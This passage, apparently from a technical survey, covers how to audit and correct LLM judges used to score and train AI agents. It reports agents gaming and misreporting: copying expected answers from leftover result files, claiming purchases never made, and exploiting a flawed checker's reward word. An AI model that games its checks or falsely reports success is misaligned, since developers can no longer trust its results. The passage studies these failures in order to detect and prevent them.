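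An agent can also read evidence it was never meant to see. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on systems that reviewed contracts and code in production, describes agents that found old result files and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tasks, but the same system scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without those files.

The developers noticed because one of the 47 reference answers contained an error that no honest attempt could reproduce. They now plant impossible cases like this one and investigate any perfect score. They also reject any proposed change that fails a mechanical check, even if a language model approves it.

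### Auditing the judge with human labels

A judge that inspects the environment still makes mistakes, and a developer needs to know how many. The basic method is to have people label a random sample of attempts and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The annotators should not see the verdicts before labeling, because the verdicts can sway them, as happened in Rosset and colleagues' study.

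Suppose an agent has made 10,000 attempts and people label 400 of them. They find 80 successes, of which the judge passed 64, and 320 failures, of which it passed 32. The judge's FPR is therefore 10% and its FNR is 20%. An approximate 95% interval for a rate *r* measured on *n* attempts is

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

This gives intervals of 6.7% to 13.3% for the false positive rate and 11% to 29% for the false negative rate. The second interval is wider mainly because the sample contains only 80 successes. Halving the width of either interval would take four times as many labels.

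Whether 400 labels are enough depends on the decision. They are enough to clearly distinguish this judge from one with an FPR of 20%. But on hard tasks where the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 39% (if its FPR is 6.7%) to 24% (if its FPR is 13.3%). For filtering, it is simpler to label only attempts that the judge passed. If about two thirds of them are real successes, 200 labels are enough to measure the precision to within about 7 points.

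Human labels are uncertain too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining several raters' scores into one label can make a judge appear to match or surpass humans, because the combined label hides how much the raters disagreed. An audit should therefore report how well raters agree on the same attempts.

Developers must also keep the attempts they use to improve the judge separate from those they use to test it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a code-quality judge's agreement fell from 80% on the 15 software directories used to tune it to 51.9% on the full set. Even if the judge had not been tuned on those 15, 12 matches would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 55% to 93%.

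Overfitting does not fully explain the fall, because engineers had scored only the first 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39. The second figure therefore mostly measures agreement between two models, and it might be higher or lower with a full set of human labels.

Tests on separate data can also be too small to help. The same developers held back 19 of 100 contract cases. The pass rate rose by 10.5 points on those 19 and by a similar 11.1 points on the rest, but the 10.5-point rise was a net gain of only two cases. Their other test sets held only four to eight cases, so a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 points.

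### Why old labels stop working

An audit measures the judge's error rates on the attempts people labelled, but those rates can change as training changes the agent's attempts. Suppose the agent in the example learns to report purchases it never made. Its true success rate stays at 20%, but the judge's FPR rises from 10% to 30%, so the judge now passes 40% of attempts instead of 24%. A developer who corrected the 40% pass rate using the old error rates would estimate a true success rate of 43% and wrongly conclude that training had more than doubled it.

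Wang's experiments with frozen judges showed that a change of this size is realistic. A sample from an earlier version of the agent or from a public benchmark would not reveal it.

The same problem affects comparisons between two agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends estimating the judge's *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If *J* clearly differs between the models, applying one set of error rates to both can make the worse one look better.

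Gupta and Joshi turn these concerns into a protocol for reporting training experiments. Its central requirement is that researchers measure the judge's two error rates on answers the policy itself has written, once when training starts and again when it ends. They may give *J* instead, as long as they state how uncertain it is. They should also test the judge with inputs designed to fool it and track a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. They should report the final version of the policy as well as the best one, since reporting only the best can hide a later collapse. The protocol also requires them to state the judge's exact version, repeat their runs, use more than one family of models, and compare the results with those from random rewards.

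The phone study only partly meets this standard, because it measured the judges' errors on attempts that did not come from the agents it then trained.

### Correcting the statistics

Once a developer knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula corrects the measured success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that medical researchers have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. If the judge passes a share *q* of all attempts, the estimated success rate is

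*s* = (*q* − FPR) / *J*.

In the example, this is (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.7 = 20%. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in *q*, and here it is about ±4.7 points. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, so a judge with a *J* of 0.2 would make the estimate very unstable.

The number of labels needed can vary widely with the share of attempts the judge passes. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10% that passes 30% of attempts, and find that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. But the corrected success rate there is zero, and much of the interval is discarded because it falls below zero. If the same judge passed half of all attempts, the corrected rate would be 33%, and their formula would require about 880 labels for the same width.

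A corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. In the example, the 400 human labels alone give a success rate of 20% ± 3.9 points, compared with ±4.7 for the corrected estimate. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence about the agent. But it can reuse labels from another batch with a different success rate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, though they often change during training.

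With fresh labels, it is better to fit all the data together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates at the same time, using a small labelled set and a large set with only the judge's verdicts. The paper's formula for the basic version gives ±3.0 points in the example, a precision that would otherwise take about 680 labels.

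The paper adds bounds on the judge's error rates. The method uses the human labels to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then looks for the failure rate that best explains the data while keeping the error rates within those ranges. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. The reduction reached about 30% when the method also estimated separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident verdicts. These reductions are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 40% more labels, respectively, and the benefit was greatest when labels were scarce.

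If the bounds are wrong, they introduce an error that more data won't remove. Which bound matters more depends on how often the agent succeeds. When it succeeds in 5% of attempts, a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the false negative rate.

These methods correct the overall success rate but not the individual verdicts. A developer may learn that 20% of attempts succeeded without learning which ones, and so cannot use the correction to remove failures from a training set.

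Some training methods apply a similar correction to the reward. One replaces the usual reward *r* with (*r* − FPR)/*J*, so that on average a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The correction has to come after the group comparison, which would otherwise cancel it. Another method needs only the FNR, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections.

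Gupta and Joshi report that the second method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the wrong answers followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

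### Abstaining and stricter rules

A judge can also avoid errors by deciding less often. VeriCUA reports precision, recall and decision rates, from which we can estimate what happened to the attempts that succeeded according to the official checkers.

| Environment | Successes | Passed | Failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 33 | 29 | 0 | 4 |
| OSWorld | 160 | 114 | 4 | 42 |
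| ScienceBoard | 40 | 24 | 3 | 13 |

VeriCUA withheld a verdict on 59 successes and wrongly failed only about seven. Its rejections were nearly always right. The simpler screenshot judge, which always decides, passed 23, 120 and 24 of the same successes. It lost about as many successes by failing them as VeriCUA did by abstaining, so abstaining was only a small disadvantage by comparison.

In filtered fine-tuning, each abstention leaves one fewer training example. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA passed a smaller share of successes when tasks had more mandatory criteria. If a judge can confirm each criterion 95% of the time, independently, it passes 77% of successes with five criteria and 60% with ten. Strict filtering therefore skews the data further towards short, simple tasks.

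Reinforcement learning needs a rule for abstentions. If they count as fails, the agent loses reward for successes that leave little evidence. Under that rule, VeriCUA's *J* would still be higher than the screenshot judge's, at 0.57 versus 0.47 on OSWorld and 0.55 versus 0.35 on ScienceBoard. Dropping these attempts from the group would be fairer to the agent, but failed attempts that leave no evidence would then escape a penalty, and an agent might learn to leave none.

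Being stricter about failures also leaves fewer verdicts to use. On the *OSReward* recordings, the model's quick first judgment marked 625 attempts as failures, and 83.8% of those verdicts were right. Keeping only the failures that a full investigation confirmed raised this to 92.7% but left only 179 verdicts.

### Remedies tested in training

Most of this evidence comes from judges that graded finished attempts.

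| Remedy | Offline evidence | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the environment | VeriCUA, AJ-Bench | INTERLOCK, fine-tuning one model |
| Human-labelled audits | Error rates and their intervals | No controlled test |
| Correcting the success rate | Lee and colleagues, Shen and colleagues | None, since it changes no verdicts |
| Correcting the reward | Not applicable | Gains when errors are random or tied to format |
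| Abstention | VeriCUA | Proposed only |

Judges that inspect the environment have also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues mention one, VAGEN, which probes the live environment after each attempt. Its developers compared it only with other model judges or with an untrained policy, so it is unclear how rewards from such a judge compare with rewards from code checkers.

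Two of the remedies covered earlier, judge hardening and sparse outside verification, have worked in reinforcement learning. The evidence for a third, panels of language-model judges, comes mostly from fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No method in their survey handled random, persistent and exploitable errors together.

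The amount of outside checking needed also varies widely. In the self-evaluation experiment, true answers to 1% of problems were enough to prevent collapse. Egashira and colleagues trained policies that could earn a reward by using a particular word, and these needed far more checking. Replacing the flawed checker with a correct one at every tenth training step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept using the word.
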